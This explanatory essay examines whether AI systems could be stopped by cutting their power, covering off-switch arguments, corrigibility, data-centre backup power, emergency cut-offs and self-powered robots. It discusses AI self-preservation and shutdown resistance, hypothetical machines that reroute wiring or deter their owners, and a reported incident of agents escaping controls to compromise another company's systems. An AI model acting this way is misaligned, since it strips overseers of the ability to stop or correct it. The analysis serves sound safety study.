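# Switching off an AI by cutting its power: the case for and against

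## The case for cutting the power, and what it assumes

In discussions of AI safety, an off-switch is any means by which people can stop a running AI system, whether they cut its power or send it a command. Cutting the power is the simpler idea. Computers need electricity and people supply it, so people can stop a computer that becomes dangerous. This argument is common enough that *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists it among the technical objections to worrying about AI, under the heading "We can Always just Turn it Off".

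Physically, a modern AI system is a large file and the computers that run it. The file holds the model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to inputs. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. It happens on chips, many of them in data centres (buildings full of networked computers), and stops when the chips lose power. The weights remain on disk, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can start the model again.

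The argument appeals largely because cutting the power doesn't require understanding the AI. Researchers cannot yet reliably read a large model's aims from its weights, but an operator can open a circuit breaker without knowing them. The breaker works however intelligent the system is, because the system needs electricity to run. If the argument holds, people can leave many hard questions about AI goals unanswered for now, since they can shut the system down whatever the answers are.

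### Defenders and a reply

Alan Turing mentioned cutting the power to a thinking machine in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, and *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, opens with his line about "turning off the power". But Turing was hardly advocating it. His sentence begins "Even if we could", and he meant that thinking machines would humble the human species whether or not people could still switch them off. In another talk that year, quoted in Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, he expected the machines "to take control" at some stage.

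Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that any machine should have an accessible off switch, and that a machine with any tendency towards self-preservation should have one it cannot block. The paper reviews *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a machine far more intelligent than people could come to dominate them. Davis thinks such a switch is easy to arrange because people build the machine. They can place a device inside the robot, where the robot cannot get at it, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a particular signal. He thinks the machine probably cannot find out how the device works and certainly cannot prevent it from working.

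This proposal is better than a plug in a wall because the grenade sits inside the machine, so it would stop a robot running on its own battery as well as one on a cable. But the signal has to reach the grenade, and the AI system has to stay in the body that holds it. If someone copies the weights to another computer, the grenade would not stop the copy.

Davis's confidence rests on a wider disagreement with Bostrom. He doubts that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. If so, a machine could be much cleverer than its makers and still be unable to get into a box they had sealed. Davis also wants conventional, well-understood programs, not AI, to run the power grid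 and the nuclear arsenal. This matters to the off-switch argument because an AI system that ran the grid would have some control over its own electricity. He concedes that some "foolish or malicious person" might build a superintelligence that controls its own switch, and for that reason he does not object to rules that would halt research far short of human-level intelligence.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation* is a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how people could keep advanced AI under control. Its main answer to the elephant comparison is that an AI could think much faster than people. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. Physical bottlenecks could still slow such a machine, according to the reply, and people could monitor it more easily if progress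 required a new particle accelerator.

MIRI comments only briefly on the switch itself, saying that shutdown buttons still require solutions to the problems of corrigibility (roughly, getting a system to accept correction) and of keeping a machine stable while it modifies itself. Naming these problems does not show that Davis's sealed device would fail. The speed figure does not show this either, because a machine cannot move a relay just by thinking quickly. But thinking quickly might give it plenty of time to work out who could open the box and what would persuade them.

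More recent supporters have been vaguer about the mechanism. In September 2026 Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted President Donald Trump as expecting that people will "always have something to stop them", namely "a little gear". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the president's support for a kill switch and said that advanced AI systems "need a robust off-switch". Trump was predicting that people will have the means to stop a dangerous machine, while Aguirre was demanding that someone provide them.

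The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an off-switch that has yet to be built. Its open questions include what a minimal version would look like, which new institutions might have to run it, and how widely AI could spread before building it became infeasible. Davis's switch stops one robot, while this one would have to stop dangerous AI activity across a country or several.

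### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument for cutting the power needs six premises:

1. The machine depends on power from outside itself.
2. The people who want to stop it control that power.
3. The system runs nowhere else.
4. The system does not prevent the cut.
5. People notice the danger and decide to act in time.
6. The cost of the cut is bearable.

If all six premises are true of a given system on a given day, cutting the power works. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) grant that switching a system off often works, and point out that it does so when people find the danger in time (premise 5), when the danger is in one place (premise 3), and when stopping it creates no greater hazard (premise 6).

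Yampolskiy quotes a complaint by Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and collapse if any one of them fails. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the off-switch argument, which needs all six of its premises to be true. For illustration, if each premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true and the premises were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

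The six premises are probably not independent. A system capable enough to block the cut is also more likely to have copied itself elsewhere and hidden what it was doing. This clustering improves the overall odds: if all six premises always failed together, the chance of success would be 90 per cent. But when the cut does fail, it is more likely to fail for several reasons at once. A good record of switching off ordinary faulty software therefore gives limited reassurance about the system people would most want to stop.

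Premise 1 holds for a tethered machine, meaning one that stops when people withdraw something it cannot supply itself, usually mains electricity. It fails for a self-powered machine, which carries or collects enough energy to keep running after outside power goes. So one standard objection is that the argument covers only tethered machines. The other objections are to premises 2 to 6, and they can apply even to a machine that is plugged into the wall. An answer to one kind of objection may not answer the other. For example, a government able to black out every data centre in the country would still need another way to stop a solar-powered robot, and a ban on such robots would not recall any copied files.

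Premise 2 refers to "people", but the argument often doesn't specify which people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that if malicious actors run the system, everyone else has no off-switch for it. As with Davis's foolish or malicious person, whoever is able to cut the power may want the system to keep running.

Premise 3 draws the most confident attacks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns, in a subsection titled "Why can't we just unplug it?", that a decentralised system has no central switch. Axios makes a similar point about today's strong systems, which run across many computers, so that there is "no single plug to pull". A company that owns all those computers can still shut the system down, though it has many plugs to pull. But if people outside the company hold copies, the system will keep running even after the company cuts the power to all its own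 computers.

Turing's nephew, Sir John, told Information Age that anything able to communicate with other computers and spread itself around the world "has escaped in the instant that it is invented". That goes too far. An AI that can send messages to a computer can't necessarily run on it, and a large model needs suitable hardware wherever it goes.

Premise 4 matters most when the AI system is an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, repeats Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay on. Conitzer calls the argument far from watertight in this simple form, and *The Off-Switch Game* cites the opposite opinion, that an AI system has no reason to resist unless somebody programs self-preservation into it. Sienicki and Sienicki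 take a middle position. They hold that staying on may be useful to some systems under some constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable system will resist. Behaviour that prevents, delays or evades a shutdown is called shutdown resistance, whatever its cause.

Researchers call software interruptible if people can stop or override it without its learning either to avoid the interruption or to seek it. An example on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities shows why both conditions matter. An automatic paperclip factory loses output whenever its owners shut it down, so it learns to route its supply wiring around the switches. The owners could compensate it with a reward for each interruption, but then it might learn to misbehave so that they shut it down.

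Corrigibility is a stronger property. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps attempts to correct it or turn it off. Nate Soares and colleagues, in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, set four requirements:

- The system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
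- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The last two go well beyond not resisting. An agent that simply didn't care about its off-switch would have no reason to repair a broken one, and might accidentally break a working one while doing its job. This is why MIRI's answer to Davis focused on corrigibility, which would remove the AI's reason to tamper with the switch, whereas a sealed device just keeps the AI from reaching it.

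Premise 5 requires someone to see the problem while cutting the power can still help. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that by the time people realise their mistake, it may be too late to use an off-switch even if they have one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that a catastrophe could unfold very quickly. In both scenarios, the switch may still work, but people fail to act in time.

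The everyday version of the argument often leaves out premise 6. The blog Conscious Entities mentions a colleague who used to say that if computers "got cheeky" one could just pull the plug out, and asks what happens when the computer is running air traffic control. Without it, controllers would have to land planes with pencil and paper. A safe state is one in which a stopped machine does no further harm, and some machines are not in a safe state when their power is off. The blog proposes sensible remedies: back-up systems, simpler substitutes that are good enough, and controls that people can take over by hand. However, someone has to prepare and pay for these before anything goes wrong.

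*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* extends the worry to AI inside power grids, communication networks and the financial system, where a shutdown might disrupt civilisation. Switching off an AI could also be politically difficult. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that people may one day liken it to murder. Conscious Entities also imagines, half-seriously, a paperclip factory clever enough to arrange its work so that any stoppage would be catastrophic, and to make sure its owners know it. The factory could then deter them from cutting the power without physically interfering with the supply.

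### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could "just unplug" an AI system that became too dangerous. His answer became the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*. Sourbut examines only what makes anything hard to stop, and sets aside whether a machine would have a motive to resist. He identifies six properties and illustrates them mostly with things other than computers. He does not group the properties by premise, but they are fairly easy to group that way.

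| Property | Why it makes the cut harder | One of Sourbut's examples | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods | 5 |
| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power, or its harmful ends, until late | Coups involving treachery | 5 |
| Robustness | It has many points of failure, and people must find and hit each one | Decentralised insurgencies | 3 |
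| Dependence | Stopping it damages other things that people value | Large banks | 6 |
| Defence | It can act against people who try to stop it, or deter them | Militaries | 4 |
| Expansionism | It replicates, spreads or grows | Computer viruses | 3 |

Sourbut singles out expansionism because it tends to bring the others with it. Exponential growth is easy to miss at first and then very fast, and a system that has replicated has spare copies. Dependence is also a bigger obstacle than the table shows, because whatever a shutdown would destroy is valuable to someone, who then has a reason to oppose it. Sourbut asks who the "we" intending to unplug the system are, and how "we" would come to agree, which is the same problem as with "people" in premise 2.

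Analogies with floods and banks cannot show that any AI system has these properties. Sourbut claims only that there are plausible paths to them, that they come in degrees, and that enough of any one could make a system very hard to unplug. When he wrote, he judged that AI systems were not yet sophisticated enough to build redundancy for themselves. That judgement is less reassuring after a 2026 incident, described by Axios, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Breaking into another company's computers is a step towards keeping a spare copy of oneself running there, though still some way short of it.

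None of the six properties concerns where the energy comes from. Every system Sourbut describes could run entirely on mains electricity and still be very hard to stop, so his list is an argument against premises 2 to 6 but not premise 1. He is not optimistic about remedies. He writes that faster shutdown mechanisms for servers and data centres "may be a minor palliative" against rapidity, and he suggests nothing against robustness. His main advice is to avoid building systems that people cannot unplug.

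That advice conflicts with commercial incentives. An AI system might gain from hiding its harmful ends, defending itself or replicating, but its developers have mixed feelings at most about those properties. They do want robustness, and to a large extent rapidity and dependence, because products that never go down, improve quickly and become indispensable help them compete for customers. Sourbut expects the first real trouble to come from dependence, as much through people's emotional attachment to AI companions as through economic need. Robustness is already routine engineering. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and Sourbut reports that they plan for keeping a service running when somebody cuts the power to some of the machines.

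## How power reaches a data centre, and what a cut stops

Most large data centres take their electricity from the public grid and keep batteries and generators in case the grid fails. Operators install this backup to protect customers from storms and broken equipment, but it works just as well when somebody cuts the grid supply on purpose. Whether a cut stops the computers depends on where along the supply it is made.

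### From the grid to the chip

A large site usually draws power from high-voltage transmission lines through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The local utility can open breakers there and disconnect the whole site almost instantly, either on its own decision or on the orders of the regional grid operator. A Texas law from June 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires data centres and other large non-critical users to accept cuts when the grid operator has to reduce demand in an emergency, according to the trade news site Utility Dive.

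Texas's Senate Bill 6 is about how much power a site takes from the grid, although Thomas calls it a "kill switch" law in *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of data centres that generate their own electricity. A site can take no power from the grid and still compute. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.S.B. 6*, which covers a committee version of the bill, the grid operator could have a large site told either to reduce its demand for electricity or to start its own generators, so a site could comply by starting its generators and keep all its computers running.

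The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) comes after the substation and takes over the moment the grid voltage drops. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three common designs in its *Incident Review*. Some sites have central battery units that each carry 2 to 5 megawatts. Others put many small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks that hold the computers. The third design uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

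The batteries only have to last until the generators are running. 7x24 Exchange, an association for people who run critical facilities, says this typically takes less than 30 seconds, and up to a minute at some sites with many generators. As a result, operators have been buying less battery capacity. Agee, in *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, describes a fall in battery runtime from a norm of 30 minutes in 2010 to a common baseline of five.

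From the UPS, power passes through distribution units, which are cabinets of breakers that divide it among the racks. It then enters each server's power supply, which feeds the chips. Staff can open a breaker at any of these points. A server that loses power stops in a fraction of a second, because its power supply stores very little energy. But racks with their own batteries keep running for a few minutes after a breaker upstream opens. Many servers also have two power cords on separate routes, so they keep running if only one is unplugged.

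A hypothetical site draws a steady 100 megawatts and has five minutes of battery power and two days of generator fuel. The batteries hold 100 × 5/60, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours. The fuel can supply 100 × 48, or 4,800 megawatt-hours, nearly 600 times as much.

| Where the cut falls | Who can make it | What takes over | When the chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid line or substation | The utility or the site's staff | Batteries, then generators | After about two days, or later if more fuel arrives |
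| Grid supply and generators together | The site's staff, or firefighters at the site | Batteries | After about five minutes |
| Everything, including the batteries | Site staff, or whoever can reach an emergency button | Nothing | Almost at once |
| Every feed to one rack | A technician | Nothing, unless the rack has its own battery | Almost at once, in that rack only |

After the utility disconnects this site, it can power itself for two days. It then depends on fuel deliveries.

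Backup sometimes fails. ABB's *Improving performance of backup generators* describes a storm in which an Amazon data centre lost grid power and the generators were slow to take over. The batteries ran down, and servers began to lose power after about seven minutes. Stabilising the generators took another ten minutes, and they then ran for more than 30 hours. According to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report from the data-centre research group Uptime Institute, operators blame UPS failures most often for their power outages, followed by transfer switches and generators. Even so, an emergency shutdown plan should not rely on the backup failing.

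Some AI sites have much less backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data centre near Atlanta whose grid supply is so reliable that the company can do without on-site generators, UPS systems and double cords for its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The site has some energy storage to smooth out swings in demand, but a utility cut would probably stop the GPUs quickly. Donnellan and colleagues report that developers built some other large training sites in a hurry, using designs from cryptocurrency mining that include relatively little backup. They also see a more recent trend towards sturdier sites, and think inference, the running of trained models, clearly needs high reliability because customers are waiting for the answers. A grid cut is therefore more likely to stop an AI in training than one already in use.

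### Running without the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. The fault and the automatic attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid. NERC found that the data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of this load by switching the computers to backup power.

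Some of those controls count disturbances. Typically, three within a minute switch a site to backup, where it stays until staff reconnect it by hand. Most of the lasting drop came with the third dip, when about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60.

It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in that part of the United States, says that about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load moved to backup, its largest such transfer ever. The first sites to leave the grid raised its voltage, which made more sites leave. This time customers moved their load back within 30 minutes, according to the preliminary findings in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

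Neither event was an attempt to stop an AI, but both are good evidence that when grid power falters at many data centres at once, the sites disconnect from the grid and keep computing. If a government blacked out northern Virginia to stop an AI, the blackout would first start the generators at many of these sites.

The events also give some idea of whether the grid could survive a mass disconnection. When a large load disconnects suddenly, power stations briefly produce more than customers use, so frequency and voltage rise. NERC points out that planners have historically prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of large customers. In July 2026 the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. This is mildly encouraging if anyone ever needs to disconnect a few gigawatts of computing, although doing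 so in stages would be safer.

Some sites don't use the grid even on an ordinary day. Thomas, who runs the research firm Cleanview, counted 59 US data centres, most of them still being planned, whose developers plan to generate about 90 gigawatts themselves. By mid-2026 only about 2 gigawatts of that capacity was running. Elon Musk's xAI had 1,498 megawatts at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 360, and a Vantage site in Virginia had 132. Thomas expects roughly 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 by the end of 2027, depending on permits and construction.

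For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different places and dates, but they suggest sites with their own power plants were still a small part of the total.

At such sites the utility may have no breaker to open. The local utility could not connect Vantage's Virginia data centre for years, so the company brought in eight gas turbines, which have supplied all the site's power since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. But turbines need a steady supply of gas, and whoever controls the gas can stop them. Thomas reports that New Mexico has already blocked a pipeline that would have fed a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle. The state did so over permitting, not dangerous AI, but the case shows that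 a government can withhold fuel from a site that doesn't need the grid. A solar-powered computer in orbit would need neither gas nor a grid connection.

### Emergency power-off buttons

Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, which disconnects the equipment in a room or a whole facility. According to TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button*, it shuts off the backup power from the UPS, batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a university server room with a button at each exit door, any of which shuts down the entire room.

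The power-off buttons are there in case of fire, when cutting the power limits the damage and makes the room safer for rescuers. In 1959 a fire broke out in a Pentagon data centre where, according to IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), someone had stored magnetic tape too close to a light bulb. The fire did more than $6 million of damage and led to the first US fire standard for computer rooms.

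Operators dislike EPO buttons because they are easy to press by accident. IEEE calls the button "infamous" because people sometimes mistake it for the one that opens the door, and TechTarget says accidental presses have historically been a major cause of data-centre outages. In a 2025 survey reported by Donnellan and colleagues, 57 per cent of respondents said their most recent major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said their latest serious outage cost more than $1 million.

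Owners therefore sought and won looser rules. The US National Electrical Code had called for a switch at each principal exit. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* describes a revision that let owners negotiate a different location or, under stricter conditions, build without a switch. One aim was to reduce "accidental or malicious power interruption". According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018), the exemption covers computer systems that must run continuously for public safety, national security or business continuity. To qualify, a site needs an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff available at all hours, and proper fire detection and suppression.

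Losing the button may matter less for stopping an AI than it seems. A trained person with a rehearsed procedure could be more useful than a button, provided the procedure also covers the batteries and generators. A button may also cover only one room of a large site. Operators can link the buttons and control them centrally, but an AI might be able to reach the central controls if they run on networked software.

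A harder problem is that well-run sites guard these controls against sudden, unauthorised use, which an emergency might require. Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* reproduces an older US federal security control that requires staff to be able to shut off power without approaching the equipment. At the most sensitive sites, the organisation must also protect the shutoff from "accidental or unauthorized activation". Protection against vandals could also stop a worried engineer who can't reach a manager for approval.

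### What a cut destroys and what survives

A sudden power cut erases the computers' working memory. If a model is answering questions, its half-finished answers are lost, along with anything else the system hasn't saved. A training run loses its progress since the last checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained weights that the software saves at intervals. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, a cut sets it back by at most an hour, plus the time it takes to restart. Donnellan and colleagues note that AI training sites repeatedly stop and start their runs to deal with failed components, so restarting is routine.

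The checkpoints and finished weights stay on disk, so it may be possible to restart the system later. Everyone wants that after an accidental power cut, but after a deliberate one somebody has to keep the machines off, or secure or delete the files. Investigators might need the files to find out what went wrong, and deleting them would not remove copies held elsewhere.

A power cut at one site may not interrupt the service. A company with a popular model can run it at several sites, each with its own copy of the weights, and use software to send each request to a site that is working. Suppose three identical sites each run at two-thirds of capacity. If one loses power, the other two can handle all the requests by running at full capacity.

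On 1 March 2026, objects struck an Amazon cloud data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the backup generators, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. A local fire service was therefore able to cut the power to a large data centre as part of its ordinary duties.

But this did not stop Amazon's service in the country. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) reports that two of Amazon's three UAE zones were badly impaired, while the third kept operating normally, apart from some services that depended on the other two. Amazon blamed drones for the damage and began restoring services through software without waiting for the damaged buildings to come back into operation.

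Training is harder to spread across sites, because the chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly. Microsoft has nonetheless linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin and to older supercomputers over a dedicated fibre network, partly because large training jobs are outgrowing single sites. If one of the linked sites lost power, a shared training run would probably stall, but engineers could restart it from a checkpoint on the machines that still had power.

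### Vermeer's case for local cut-offs

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, by the journalist Peter Hall, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, says a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable". Where a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough. Vermeer thinks local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far.

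An operator can cut the power to its own data centre, though this may require disconnecting two cables and switching off a generator. Batteries, generators and second feeds are an obstacle to an outsider who controls only the grid. They are much less of an obstacle to staff who have the wiring diagrams and the owner's permission to turn off the backup.

The largest AI sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A site that large needs a building, a cooling plant, either a grid connection or a power station, and usually many permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an open database of such sites, compiled from satellite images and permit data. Cleanview used satellite images to count nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, and Thomas found that air-quality permits often list the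 exact turbine models.

Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to training across many distant ones. So for now, a government that wanted to stop the biggest training runs on its territory would know roughly where to send people. It would be less sure which model was running in which building, and smaller sites would be easier to miss.

Vermeer calls doing the same thing on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do", and his containment measures work only if the defenders know where the system is running. He also doubts that a company would use a switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt its operations and hurt it competitively. The EPO button is evidence for this, since it worked and data-centre owners still wanted permission to move it or do without it.

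### Rosenfeld's mechanical breakers

Ben Rosenfeld's answer to such reluctance is to have the power go off unless somebody acts to keep it on. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, wants mechanical circuit breakers, with no internet connection, on the power inputs of all significant internet infrastructure. That includes every data centre, internet provider and mobile carrier, as well as large traffic switches. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, every breaker would trip unless the human operator at that facility had intervened within the previous three hours. (Rosenfeld writes that operators would keep the breakers "open", but an open breaker interrupts the current, so he must mean closed.)

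The proposal has several advantages. A breaker with no network connection can't be hacked remotely, so an AI would have to deceive, persuade or physically reach a person. The breaker also trips by default, so it cuts the power even if the operators are dead or locked out. Rosenfeld hopes that an AI that knew this would hesitate before eliminating the people it needed to keep the power on. A breaker is also easier to inspect than a million lines of code.

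But he never mentions batteries or generators. If the breaker sat on the grid input of the 100-megawatt site, tripping it would start the generators, which would power the AI for two more days. Engineers could fix this by putting breakers after the batteries, or by making each breaker shut off the backup as well, as an EPO button does. Racks with batteries inside would need their own breakers. Microsoft's Atlanta racks draw about 140 kilowatts each, so a 100-megawatt site at that density could have around 700 of them. The simple box at the edge of the building would become a large installation with much more to inspect.

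The weekly schedule is another weakness. An AI that became dangerous just after a reset would have almost seven days before the next one. Somebody could cut the power by hand in the meantime, but the automatic breaker would not have helped. The operator also needs a reason not to reset the breaker. After fifty uneventful weeks the reset will probably be a habit, and the operator will keep renewing the power of a system that hides what it is doing. Rosenfeld admits that people might not foresee an emergency or might fail to heed it. His breakers would help most when people are unable to act, and much less when they haven't noticed anything wrong.

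Missed resets would also cause needless outages. Suppose the scheme covered 10,000 facilities and each operator forgot once in 1,000 weeks. About ten facilities would lose power needlessly every week, and some of them might be carrying emergency calls. In a real emergency, if the breakers also cut off the backup, a worldwide trip would remove far more load from the grid at once than either Virginia event did. Staggering the trips by region would reduce the shock, but it would also give an AI time to move its work to regions that still had power.

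Rosenfeld suggests starting with cryptographically protected software switches while engineers build the hardware. That would give up the plan's best feature, because a capable AI is more likely to be able to attack software than hardware. A smaller scheme looks more practical. It would place mechanical breakers after the batteries, only at the largest AI sites, and require a reset every day instead of every week. If someone forgot a reset, an AI company would lose some computing time, but the phone network would not be affected.

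## Machines that carry or collect their own energy

Every breaker described so far sits between a computer and an outside supply of electricity, so it is a safeguard only for a machine that needs that supply. This is the usual objection to premise 1 of the case for cutting the power. The objection is narrow, and would hold even if self-powered machines were rare and perfectly well behaved. If a machine only stores energy, cutting off the outside supply still stops it, but after a delay.

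The delay is easy to work out. Suppose a machine has E watt-hours in its battery, draws P watts, and collects C watts on average from sunlight or some other source. Once people withdraw the outside supply, the number of hours it keeps running is

T = E / (P − C)

If C is as large as P, the formula gives no end point, and the machine runs until something breaks, provided its battery can last the night. A server with no battery has almost no E or C and stops at once. Many machines fall in between, so it is more useful to ask how long a machine can run without help than whether it is tethered.

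A commenter on the LessWrong version of Sourbut's essay, titled *Un-unpluggability*, calls a plug "just another type of safety feature" and suggests telling an AI in a text-based world that a human can pull its plug, to see whether it reasons its way to another source of power. This demonstration might persuade some people, but it would mostly test planning. It wouldn't show whether a real machine could find enough energy to cover what it uses, because the text world's author supplies the second source of power.

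### Robots with batteries

In July 2026 the Chinese robot maker UBTech responded to critics who said its humanoid companion, which ran for only two to four hours, would not last a night. The company said this battery life was typical of full-size humanoids (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). In November it unveiled an industrial model, Walker S3, which it says runs for up to eight hours on a charge (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). Robots like these would all stop within a working day if people refused to recharge them.

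Some humanoid robots can now change their own batteries. Boston Dynamics says its Atlas robot walks to a charging station when its power runs low, swaps its batteries and goes back to work. The swap takes under three minutes, according to Electronics For You's *Humanoid Robot Swaps Batteries Autonomously to Cut Downtime*, and a battery lasts about four hours in normal use or two under heavy loads. UBTech's earlier Walker S2 has two batteries so that one can power the robot while it replaces the other, and each lasts about two hours of walking or four of standing, according to heise online's *Working 24/7*.

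As of December 2026, several makers offer or plan robots that swap their own batteries. The Chinese company Galbot advertises "24/7 continuous operation" for its S1, which runs for eight hours and swaps its own batteries, though TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* notes that this is the manufacturer's claim, not independent proof. *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* (Shaik, 2026) reports that a Samsung humanoid expected at a trade show in early 2027 will swap its batteries in ten minutes. The robots that already have this ability are not yet doing much work. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes UBTech's partnerships with large technology companies as limited so far to pilots and concept tests.

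A robot that swaps batteries is also less independent than "continuous operation" suggests, because the station needs a power source to charge them. If people cut the station's power, the robot can use only the batteries that are already charged. Suppose the station holds ten charged batteries, each good for four hours. One robot that started with a full battery could run for 44 hours, while five would have two spares each and could run for 12. If someone locked the station, they would all stop within four hours.

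A robot might look for electricity elsewhere, as some have done since the early 1960s. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's robot from that time, nicknamed the Beast, wandered the corridors, felt along the walls for outlets and plugged itself in. In 2009 PR2, a robot from the Californian company Willow Garage, opened doors and plugged itself into ordinary outlets. At 2 kilowatts, an outlet would fill a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in a little over an hour. A humanoid with the right charger could therefore run on other people's electricity, and to stop it people would have to cut power to the neighbourhood or catch it while it was charging. Catching it seems easier, since it would have to spend about an hour in every five plugged in.

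### Machines that gather energy

Solar aircraft collect their own energy in flight. Zephyr, an ultralight uncrewed aircraft from the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, charges its batteries in daylight and flies on them at night, as AALTO's *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload* describes. In *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight*, AALTO reported that one had stayed in the stratosphere for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, until 28 April 2025. It then had to ditch in the Indian Ocean. According to Aerospace America, this was the second prototype AALTO had lost in three years, and the company had yet to reach its target of 200 days.

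A much larger solar drone, with a 72-metre wingspan and more than 17,000 solar cells, flew for eight days in spring 2026 before it crashed at sea, according to Ars Technica's *Solar drone with jumbo jet wingspan broke a flight record* (2026). Although both aircraft ran on sunlight, neither came close to flying indefinitely.

Spacecraft can run for years on energy they carry or collect. NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977 with a generator that turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, and engineers have kept the probe going for more than 45 years by switching off instruments as the power declines. NASA's Opportunity rover ran on solar power on Mars for over 14 years, until a dust storm in 2018 blocked the light. People can block the light to a solar-powered machine on Earth by covering its panels with a tarpaulin, if they can reach them.

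Foraging robots are the least developed. EcoBot-III, which the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built in 2010, collected food and water and passed them to microbes that produce an electric current as they digest the food. It ran for up to seven days in a prepared arena, on far less than a watt.

Burning plants yields more power. EATR, a US military project from about the same time, planned a vehicle that would gather wood and other vegetation to fuel a steam engine. Dry wood holds about 4.5 kilowatt-hours of heat per kilogram. If a small engine turned a tenth of that into electricity, a robot drawing 500 watts day and night would need about 27 kilograms of wood a day, and would probably have to spend much of its time collecting it.

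| Machine | What it runs on | How long it runs without outside power |
|---|---|---|
| Server with no backup | Almost nothing | Less than a second |
| Humanoid robot | Its own batteries | Typically 2 to 4 hours, and up to 8 by makers' figures |
| Humanoid that swaps batteries | Any charged battery it can reach | 44 hours in the example above |
| EcoBot-III | Food and water from its arena | Up to 7 days |
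| Zephyr | Sunlight and batteries | 67 days |
| Opportunity | Sunlight and batteries | More than 14 years |
| Voyager 1 | Plutonium | More than 45 years |

A data centre with backup generators would come between the humanoids and EcoBot-III in the table. The machines at the bottom last for years but do very little computing.

### Energy budgets for a robot and a server

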